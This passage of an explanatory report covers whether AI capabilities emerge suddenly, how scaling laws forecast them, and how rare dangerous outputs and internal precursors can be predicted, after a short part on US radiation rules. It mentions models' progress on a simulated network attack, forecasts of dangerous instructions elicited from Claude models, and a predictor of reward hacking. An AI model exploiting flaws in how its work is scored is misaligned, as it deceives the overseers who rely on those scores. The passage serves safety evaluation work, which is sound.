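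Nieh, in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, answers that the proposal does not lower safety standards, because the dose limits stay the same. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) says in its press release that the limits are well below levels associated with known health effects. But a worker at the limit of 50 millisieverts a year would accumulate 100 millisieverts in two years, and INWORKS found an association with cancer within that range. Under the commission's straight-line model, one year at the limit carries a 1 in 400 risk of a fatal cancer. Richardson told Pappas that receiving the full limit every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. US workplace safety regulators consider a risk of one death per 1,000 workers significant.

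Few workers come near such a total, and ALARA is one reason. Under ALARA, the limit has mainly been a backstop. If the commission removes ALARA, workers' protection will depend more on the limit and the graded steps, so it will matter more whether they are strict enough. Martinez objects to extending the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. Under LNT, the extension doesn't raise the maximum five-year risk, because 250 millisieverts carries the same risk however it is spread over the period. But the extension lets a company give more work to someone who would otherwise have had to stop for the year.

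People also disagree about why the commission changed its mind. Chanese Forté of the Union of Concerned Scientists says that science should guide US regulation, not the wishes of the executive branch or of companies that stand to profit. The record partly supports her criticism. The commission cites no discovery since 2021 that undermines LNT, and Bahadori, who thinks the commission responded well to the order, notes that it fails to acknowledge key studies supporting the model. But the commission's case against ALARA concerns cost and enforcement, which studies of cancer cannot settle.

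The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026, and comments closed on 31 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). Michigan Public reported that month that the rule could take effect early in 2027. On 22 October the commission finalised a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. There was no sign of a final radiation rule by early December 2026.

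## Do AI capabilities appear suddenly or gradually?

Since 2022, AI researchers have disagreed about whether new abilities begin at a threshold. Unlike radiation regulators, who cannot observe the effects of the lowest doses, they can test every model they train, but much of their disagreement is about how to score the tests. Researchers have also found abrupt changes that don't depend on the scoring.

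### The claim of 2022

The best-known example comes from GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. But loss falls smoothly as models grow. It is an average over a huge variety of text, and addition is a tiny part of that text. The researchers compared the difference to that between the weather and a seasonal average, which is easier to predict. They warned that harmful abilities might also be absent from smaller models and then appear in larger ones, which would make them hard for developers to anticipate.

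In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. The scale at which an ability appeared varied between models. Arithmetic improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² training operations in GPT-3, but only at 10²³ in LaMDA, a Google model family. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower the scale needed.

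A run of failures can mislead experts, as happened with a test called Word in Context, in which a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

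These models are now obsolete, and all leading models can easily add three-digit numbers. But the shape of the curves started a debate that still matters for forecasting more dangerous abilities.

### A smooth skill under all-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that many tests accept only an exactly correct answer, which can hide partial progress. On six tasks that seemed to show emergence, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose test scores were still near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation of the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no steps to get partly right.

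In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a mathematical argument. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose that the loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

ℓ = (c/N)ᵃ,

where c and a are positive constants. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−ℓ). If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, the probability of a correct answer is

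exp(−ℓ)ᴸ = exp(−Lℓ).

This is the one-hit formula for tumours turned round, with errors in place of hits.

The same calculation works for any task with many steps. The table shows a task of 50 steps, all of which must succeed.

| Success rate at each step | Average number of steps failed | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
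| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Counting failed steps would show steady improvement from the first row to the last, while counting completed tasks would show almost nothing in the first two rows and then a steep rise. The contrast is sharper in a test with few attempts, because a model with a 90% success rate at each step would need about 580 attempts to have a 95% chance of completing the task at least once, and a model at 80% would need about 210,000.

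Schaeffer and colleagues' curve has no threshold in the toxicologist's sense, because even the smallest model has some chance of success. But as models get smaller, that chance falls faster than any power of their size, just as risk on the log-probit curve falls faster than any power of the dose at low doses. For a small enough model, an evaluator with a realistic number of attempts could not distinguish the chance of success from zero.

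### Tests on arithmetic and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by asking GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for exact answers, accuracy on the longer sums jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them. On that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

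They also repeated the all-or-nothing scoring with more questions. Every model did better than chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer.

The formula probably explains only part of the original GPT-3 result. If each three-digit sum had exactly three independent digits, overall accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. That rise is much less steep, but per-digit accuracy still more than doubles between the two biggest models, which differ 13-fold in size. There were no models between those two sizes, so nobody could see how accuracy rose from one to the other.

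Schaeffer and colleagues ran a broader test on BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks for language models. Signs of emergence appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two methods, exact matching and multiple choice. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families, researchers also had nearly 90,000 combinations in which they could find an abrupt curve by chance.

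The 92% depends partly on how often BIG-Bench uses those two methods, so the rescored sums are stronger evidence. In another direct test, the researchers rescored tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice scoring. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which takes account of the probability a model gives to each option. The researchers could also create jumps by changing the scoring. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff.

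Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the apparent emergence existed only because of the choice of metric. The institute's article suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper makes the narrower claim that some earlier claims of emergence appear to be mirages, and it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

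Multiple-choice questions are the harder case for the argument. A model's answer to one question flips abruptly from wrong to right when the correct option becomes the most probable. But if questions differ in difficulty, the answers should flip at different model sizes, and average accuracy should rise gradually, as a population with varied tolerances responds gradually to a poison. Average accuracy would jump only if many answers flipped at about the same size.

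### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test results against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

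On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Two of the four were collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and the other two were the same set of mathematical word problems in each language. Du and colleagues describe such an ability with a threshold model. Performance above chance is zero while the loss is above some value η, and increases as the loss falls further. If loss depends on size as

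L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)ᵃ,

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, the ability begins at

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/a).

A developer who knew η could use this formula to calculate the size at which an ability will begin, but developers can measure η only after some model has passed it.

Du and colleagues tested the metric argument directly by rescoring the exam questions using the probability that a model gave to the correct option. The turning point remained. The Brier score had been improving before that point, but this doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model can improve its score a great deal by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. A model that gives 100% to a wrong answer scores 2 (lower is better), while a model that gives 25% to each of four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Before the turning point, the models in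 the study did no better than 0.75. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have the same explanation.

This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every flat curve, but the researchers applied the continuous scores only to the exam questions. All-or-nothing scoring might still explain the results on the word problems, which take several steps. A loss of 2.2 is also meaningful only for models trained on the same text, divided into tokens the same way. As with chemicals, a true threshold is hard to distinguish from a curve that starts out very flat.

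The curves also show that an ability can start abruptly but grow gradually. After the turning point, scores kept climbing as the loss fell, so an evaluator who tested models often enough would have some warning between the first sign of the ability and its full strength.

### Abrupt changes inside the network

If an ability appears suddenly, something inside the network should change at the same time. The clearest known example is the formation of induction heads. A language model contains many attention heads, components that use earlier text to help predict the next token. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head makes "Lovelace" a more likely prediction.

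*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads form within a short window of training, during which models become much better at using earlier text. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared in small models trained on different data. Within that window, the models became worse at predicting tokens that broke an earlier pattern, as expected if they had started to copy. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), accuracy on a simple task reached 99.99% after a sudden fall in loss that coincided with the formation of the heads.

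A sudden change can still be predictable. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified network, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of text the network works with, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. This law covers one well-understood component in a simplified setting, but a forecaster would need one for abilities such as writing an exploit.

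Grokking is another abrupt change during training. A small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2) soon gets every training example right but fails on new ones. After a long plateau, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that such networks learn to treat addition as rotation around a circle. They traced this mechanism back through training and found that it had grown gradually during the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped later, as the network completed the mechanism and discarded the memorised answers.

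Grokking thus appears abruptly in a network's behaviour but develops gradually inside it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive measures of this internal progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for because the network had already learned to add. An evaluator who wants early warning of a dangerous ability that no model yet has would have no finished mechanism to work from.

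More recent work has found abrupt changes in ordinary, though small, language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a public set of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, a gap of at most 1,000 training steps out of 143,000. Because this score is a probability, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

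Baherwani and colleagues also identified a cause of the leap, which came when several attention heads learned which parts of the input to attend to. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the version saved just before the leap, that earlier version could do most of what the later one could, so it already had nearly everything else it needed. This matters for evaluators because a model that fails completely may be missing only one component.

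Abrupt changes like these can occur while the overall loss falls smoothly. A model that learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at different times, can improve gradually on average. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss such a theory and call it very interesting. Smooth scaling laws are therefore weak evidence that any particular skill will emerge gradually.

### Luck in training

Pythia's developers trained ten versions at each of the sizes that Baherwani and colleagues studied. The versions differed in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue the sequence, and the others learned it at widely varying times. All ten models at 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten at 410 million, and larger models tended to learn it earlier. Size seems to affect the odds of learning a skill by a given time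 more than it sets a fixed point at which the skill appears.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that random variation between training runs explains many apparent jumps in capability. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. As size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually.

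Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump is most likely to appear at the third size, but it may appear at the second or fourth, and none of these sizes is a real threshold. A toxicologist who tested one rat at each dose would have the same problem. Each rat either gets a tumour or does not, so the toxicologist would need many rats at each dose to see that the risk rises steadily.

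Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and still found the two clusters. The networks therefore did differ in what they had learned, contrary to the strongest version of the metric argument. But different seeds succeeded at different sizes, which is evidence against a single critical size.

There was one true threshold, in the number of layers. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. At three layers, some networks suddenly did very well, but most still failed. A skill can therefore be possible at a much smaller size than the one at which a typical model has it. Someone who trains only one network at each size will probably miss the smaller size and mistake the larger one for the minimum.

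Repeating a full training run of a large language model many times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by erasing part of the last layer of public Qwen2.5 models and retraining each model with 80 different seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model again split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format with every seed.

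This shows that luck can matter in a real language model, but mostly for whether it learns how to answer a multiple-choice question. It is weaker evidence that luck affects whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. The multiple-choice format also cannot fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because scores improved steadily on one of their tests that used nearly the same format as MMLU.

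### What counts as success in an attack

By 2026 theorists were treating emergence and grokking as separate phenomena. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) attributes some apparent emergence to nonlinear scoring and describes grokking as delayed generalisation. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) says there is still little rigorous theory of emergence, and proposes defining it by what happens as a model's size, data and training all grow without limit. That definition may help mathematicians, but evaluators can't use it to predict what the next model will do or when a capability will appear.

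Safety forecasts also need a score that corresponds to harm. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous scores for forecasting, but acknowledge that the best score may depend on what people care about. A sum with one wrong digit still shows some skill at arithmetic, but an attacker who completes 45 of the 50 steps needed to take over a network may have gained nothing. If harm depends on completing every step, the sharp rise in the last column of the table is a sharp rise in danger, even though the underlying skill grew smoothly.

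Other harms come in degrees. A model that writes more convincing fraudulent emails does more damage with each improvement, and one that solves half of a novice's laboratory problems may help the novice even if it could never carry out the whole project. For these harms, the continuous score is the better measure, and evaluators who waited for a model to complete the whole task would notice the danger too late.

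Unlike those in the 50-step example, the steps of a real attack also vary in difficulty and are not independent. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack. If each step were equally hard and the attack ended at the first failure, that average would imply a success rate of about 95% per step and a 22% chance of finishing, but the model never finished. Claude Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would imply a 46% chance, and it finished 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the gap between 46% and 30%, but both models finished less often than their averages would imply, as one would expect if later steps are harder. In that case, an evaluator would learn more from testing the hardest steps separately than from the average.

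The ability to recover from mistakes matters even more. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of steps but can notice each failure and retry once, with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing all 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 61%. A better program for running the model could produce that increase at once, without any new training.

To forecast success on the whole task, evaluators must also predict the success rate per step precisely. In a 50-step task, a 1% relative improvement in the success rate per step raises the success rate on the whole task by more than half. If evaluators predict that the next model will succeed at 97% of steps and it succeeds at 99%, it will finish the task 61% of the time rather than the 22% they expected.

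## How well do smaller models predict what larger ones can do?

Companies often train a series of small models before a large one and extrapolate from their results. This lets them forecast the large model's loss, its error in predicting text, fairly well. Test scores are harder to forecast, and abilities that none of the small models has are the hardest.

### Loss

The usual scaling law for a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens of text, is

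L = L∞ + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

If a developer splits the training compute C optimally between parameters and data, the loss L minus the irreducible loss L∞ falls as a power of C. Researchers estimate L∞ and the other constants in this relationship from small training runs.

Such laws had a reputation for being unreliable when researchers fitted them to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer chooses before training. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

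Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would need about 37 tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger to have a 95% chance of finding one. Someone who makes the same few tries at every size will therefore make the small models look worse than they are and get the slope wrong. The extra tries on small models take little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

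The well-tuned laws held over about a tenfold increase in size. Beyond that, small errors grew. When the team fitted the law to independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values of L∞. Two invented curves show why this matters:

| Compute C | Loss if L = 2 + C^(−0.15) | Loss if L = 1.5 + 1.5C^(−0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
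| 100 | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 1.93 |

Someone with data up to 100 units of compute could hardly tell these curves apart. Suppose an ability begins when the loss falls to 2.2, as Du and colleagues found for some exam questions. The first curve reaches that loss at about 46,000 units and the second at about 4,800. If the ability begins at a loss of 2.0 instead, it appears at about 200,000 units on the second curve and never on the first.

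Lourie's team had the same difficulty comparing two network designs. When they let each design have its own L∞, the one that was worse at the tested sizes seemed to overtake the other eventually. When they assumed a common L∞, it never did. As with many chemicals, the prediction far from the data depended on an assumption about the curve. They recommend comparing designs near the data, which is sensible for choosing a design but doesn't help predict what happens at a thousand times the scale.

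### From loss to test scores

To say anything about abilities, a forecaster has to link loss to performance. The common choice is a logistic curve, on which the score rises in an S-shape from chance to some ceiling as the loss falls:

score = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀))).

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested this link on 66 tasks. They gave the logistic curve each model's true loss, so any error came from the link and not from a bad loss forecast. The average error was 3.56 percentage points. But the models were small and their scores didn't vary much, so even a crude guess could come close. On the MMLU exam questions, the logistic curve was off by 3.6 points, while guessing the average score from the training data was off by 3.9.

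The same team trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead. It used the loss on individual words and the scores from the first fifth of a training run to predict scores over the rest, and it cut the average error to 1.99 points. Its stated ranges were also about right, with 77.6% of results falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%. But its task is narrower than a safety forecaster's, because it needs data from the start of the run it is predicting. On unfamiliar model families, the logistic curve's error was about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models.

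The average also hides large differences between tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fluctuated, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

Small changes in set-up could alter the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and then fell as models got larger in one study, but rose steadily in another that differed in details such as the network's design and the number of answer options. Researchers also trained models on two different collections of text, and which collection seemed better for a reading test depended on which separate text they used to measure the loss.

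The 39% comes from one set of fairly small models, so it is not a general success rate for forecasting. Some trends may have been invisible only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. But nobody can tell in advance whether a new task will be predictable. An evaluator would have to establish a regular trend for an ability that matters to safety before relying on it, and that requires models that already show some of the ability.

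Loss predicts a model's capabilities better when the training data stay fixed, as in Du and colleagues' experiments. Lourie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that, with fixed data, the relationship between loss and capabilities holds even across different network designs. But a company will usually want better data as well as more compute for its next model, so the data are unlikely to stay fixed.

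### Abilities that small models almost never show

Ordinary tests record a success rate of 1 in 10,000 as zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates by letting a model keep trying until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times per question. If the first r successes take K attempts, the estimated rate is r/K. They then assumed, much as Schaeffer and colleagues did in their argument about scoring, that the success rate P depends on size as

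P = exp(−cN^(−α)),

so that log(−log P) plotted against log N is a straight line. They fitted a separate line to each question, because a small model may have mastered the easy questions before it makes any progress on the hard ones. Models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters gave these forecasts for a model of 2.4 billion:

| Test | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, models trained on code | 5.99% | 5.99% |
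| Writing code, models trained on code and other text | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.31% | 0.26% |

These are good forecasts of very weak abilities. Even the largest model would have a 70% chance of failing all of 100 attempts at the date questions. However, the forecasts extrapolated only to 1.6 times the parameters, or about 2.6 times the compute. The near-perfect first result was probably lucky, since the error on the film test was 19%.

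The method failed on at least five of eight tasks that required a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. Success rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. Hu et al. (2023) suggested that the networks had two mechanisms for the task, one of which was useless in small models but improved faster with size and took over in larger ones. They showed that a two-mechanism curve fitted the scores but did not look for the mechanisms inside the networks. Similarly, in the ED01 mouse study, the tumour that dominated at high doses was not the one that dominated at low doses.

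Sampling on this scale would be expensive for long tasks. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues estimate in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) that one attempt at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. At that price, 100,000 attempts would cost $300 million to $500 million.

A cheaper approach is to help the small models until they succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They used the same kind of threshold curve as Du and colleagues, with the ability beginning when the loss falls to some value E. Fine-tuning moved the threshold towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. With D examples, the threshold was

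E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

They fitted this to several values of D, then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate where the ability would begin without fine-tuning. They used versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one on all four tests. They then tried forecasting from weaker and weaker versions. On exam questions and school mathematics, they could still predict the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but the other two tests required models with about half.

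OpenAI, by contrast, had predicted some of GPT-4's test results from models with a thousandth of its compute, but on tasks that the smaller models could already partly do. If a company's next model uses ten times the compute of its last, a method that works only up to four times the compute will miss some of the new model's abilities. Snell and colleagues also predicted that models in Meta's LLaMA 2 series would start to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but nobody has been able to check this because the series stopped at 70 billion.

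Fine-tuning has another drawback when the ability is dangerous. To test for network attacks, for example, evaluators would need worked examples of attacks and would be training a model to carry them out. If the training succeeded, they would learn about a present risk as well as a future one, because anyone with the same model and examples could do the same.

Van Adrichem and colleagues left the models unchanged and gave them hints. They showed a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and varied the amount of help H. Hints play the role of high doses in an animal test, since they produce effects that are frequent enough to count. More help acted much like more compute, so the team could fit one S-shaped curve to both. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, the score was

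σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃),

where σ is the logistic function. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a larger model working alone.

On a set of school mathematics problems, a forecast based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% scored by a model trained with 10²³. The forecast included the smaller models' scores with hints, and a curve fitted only to their unaided scores was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. One unaided curve, fitted to two small models that scored almost nothing on competition mathematics, predicted nearly 100% for a larger model that got 12%.

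The thousandfold range is much wider than Snell's fourfold one, but it comes from one series of models and one test. It also depended on repeating the training runs. When the team used a single run at most sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Their main results leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero without help, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that then failed to appear.

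Nobody has reported using hints to forecast a dangerous ability. The team suggests replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. For example, an evaluator could start a model at step 20 of the 32-step network attack. This requires a correct solution, which exists for a simulated attack that experts designed but may not exist for an attack no person has worked out.

### Relations across model families

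Few outsiders can afford to train their own series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. They found that three scores, each combining results from eight standard benchmarks, accounted for about 97% of the variation on those benchmarks. The first score alone accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, this general score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, though some families got more ability from the same compute than others.

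They then used the combined scores to predict results on other tasks, fitting the curves to 47 weaker models and checking them on 30 stronger ones. Wei and colleagues had called four of these tasks emergent. With so many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves, which the team could often predict from models that did only slightly better than chance. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of AI agents from clearly weaker models. They published their curves for the emergent tasks in May 2024, and that September they found the curves fitted 20 newer models well, including one with 405 billion parameters.

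Publishing the curves first makes this unusually strong evidence. But the predictions for the newer models started from those models' own benchmark scores. An evaluator can use the method to predict how a finished model will probably do on an expensive test, or what to expect once models reach a certain general score, but not when a company will reach that score. Compute is a poor guide across companies, because training after the main run can bring out very different amounts of ability in models with similar compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

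*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar shortcut for estimating uplift. Trials with people can take months, and newer models are out by then. The shortcut would use past trials to estimate how uplift depends on public benchmark scores, then apply that formula to new models. So far this is only a proposal. The formula would need a weight for each benchmark, and there are only a handful of trials to fit the weights to, so many different formulas would match the past results equally well.

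### Rare failures at large scale

A model can also become more dangerous because more people use it. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains dangerous instructions. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of finding one, while a public service that answers a million prompts will almost certainly produce several.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from small tests to heavy use. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability p of the unwanted behaviour, which is often above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores. In many datasets, these lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in 10,000 or 100,000.

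The team asked Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a lognormal model fitted to all the prompts. A distribution that describes most of a population well can be badly wrong about its extremes, as with people's tolerance of chemicals. The average error of the team's forecasts was a factor of about 50, so those that missed must often have missed by a lot.

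These tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source. Real users may send kinds of prompts that the testers never thought of, and attackers will look for them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a type of prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test with a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred. They tried the method on real prompts that a filter had marked as toxic, and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

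Toxicologists face a version of this problem when a study doesn't include a small group of very sensitive people. Unlike toxicologists, Schwarzer and Niekum can change the thing they are testing. They trained models so that a line through a small sample would correctly predict the worst cases in a large one. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 and made the worst cases less severe. A kind of prompt missing even from the training set would presumably remain a problem.

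### Warning signs inside the network

All these methods measure what models do. If a component inside the network has to form before an ability can appear, detecting that component might give advance warning of the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with induction heads, which let a model copy earlier patterns. An induction head uses information about which token came before each position in the text, and a simpler component that forms first, the previous-token head, supplies it.

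Howe trained 45 transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random seeds. He designed the other 15 so that they could never learn to copy. Ten of these were trained on text without any repetition, so there was nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. These 15 runs are the equivalent of control animals and make it possible to count false alarms.

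All 30 ordinary networks learned to copy, after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Howe's rule raised an alarm when the previous-token score reached 0.10. The alarm came before the ability in every one of these runs, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. Networks with earlier alarms also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the loss curve ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps' warning, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. None of the blocked runs set off the alarm.

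He used half of the ordinary runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, which contained the true time in all 15 of the other runs. Before training any more networks, he publicly recorded the rule and the interval so that he could not adjust them afterwards. The interval then contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

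Howe next tried to make his rule fail. He built a language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. Training therefore favored previous-token heads whether or not the network could go on to copy, and the rule gave false alarms in all 10 blocked runs. He had planned a stricter rule for this case, which also required early signs of copying in the network's output. It gave no false alarms in those 10 runs and a median warning of 1,900 steps in the ordinary ones.

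The fixed interval also failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, and halving the amount of text per training step had a similar effect. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance, however long that took. He used this to set a new interval, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and the ability appeared within it in all five runs at a learning rate he had not used before.

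This is careful work, but the samples are small. The interval held in five out of five tests, which could happen even if it holds only 55% of the time. Across all the experiments, the better version of the alarm stayed silent in 33 blocked runs, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The experiments also cover only one ability, which researchers already understood well, in networks small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. In public models of up to about a billion parameters, the precursor again formed before the ability, but Howe could not test the timing because there was only one run per set-up.

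For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows of a precursor. Even if researchers find one, a company that trains a single enormous model has no blocked copies on which to count false alarms, and it may change its training methods before it can recalibrate the interval. There are hints that internal signals can predict other kinds of behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a predictor that uses measurements from training to forecast reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Given one case that later shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, it would rate the first as the higher risk about 82% of the time. A developer could use that to decide where to look, but it would be weak grounds for concluding that a model is safe.

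A precursor is much like a key event in a chemical's mode of action. In both cases, researchers claim that one observable change must happen before another, and they must rule out other routes. Howe's constructed language shows how a precursor can occur for an unrelated reason, just as cells may divide faster without a tumour following. For this reason, toxicologists usually require a sequence of key events, and Howe's stricter rule moves toward this by combining two signs.

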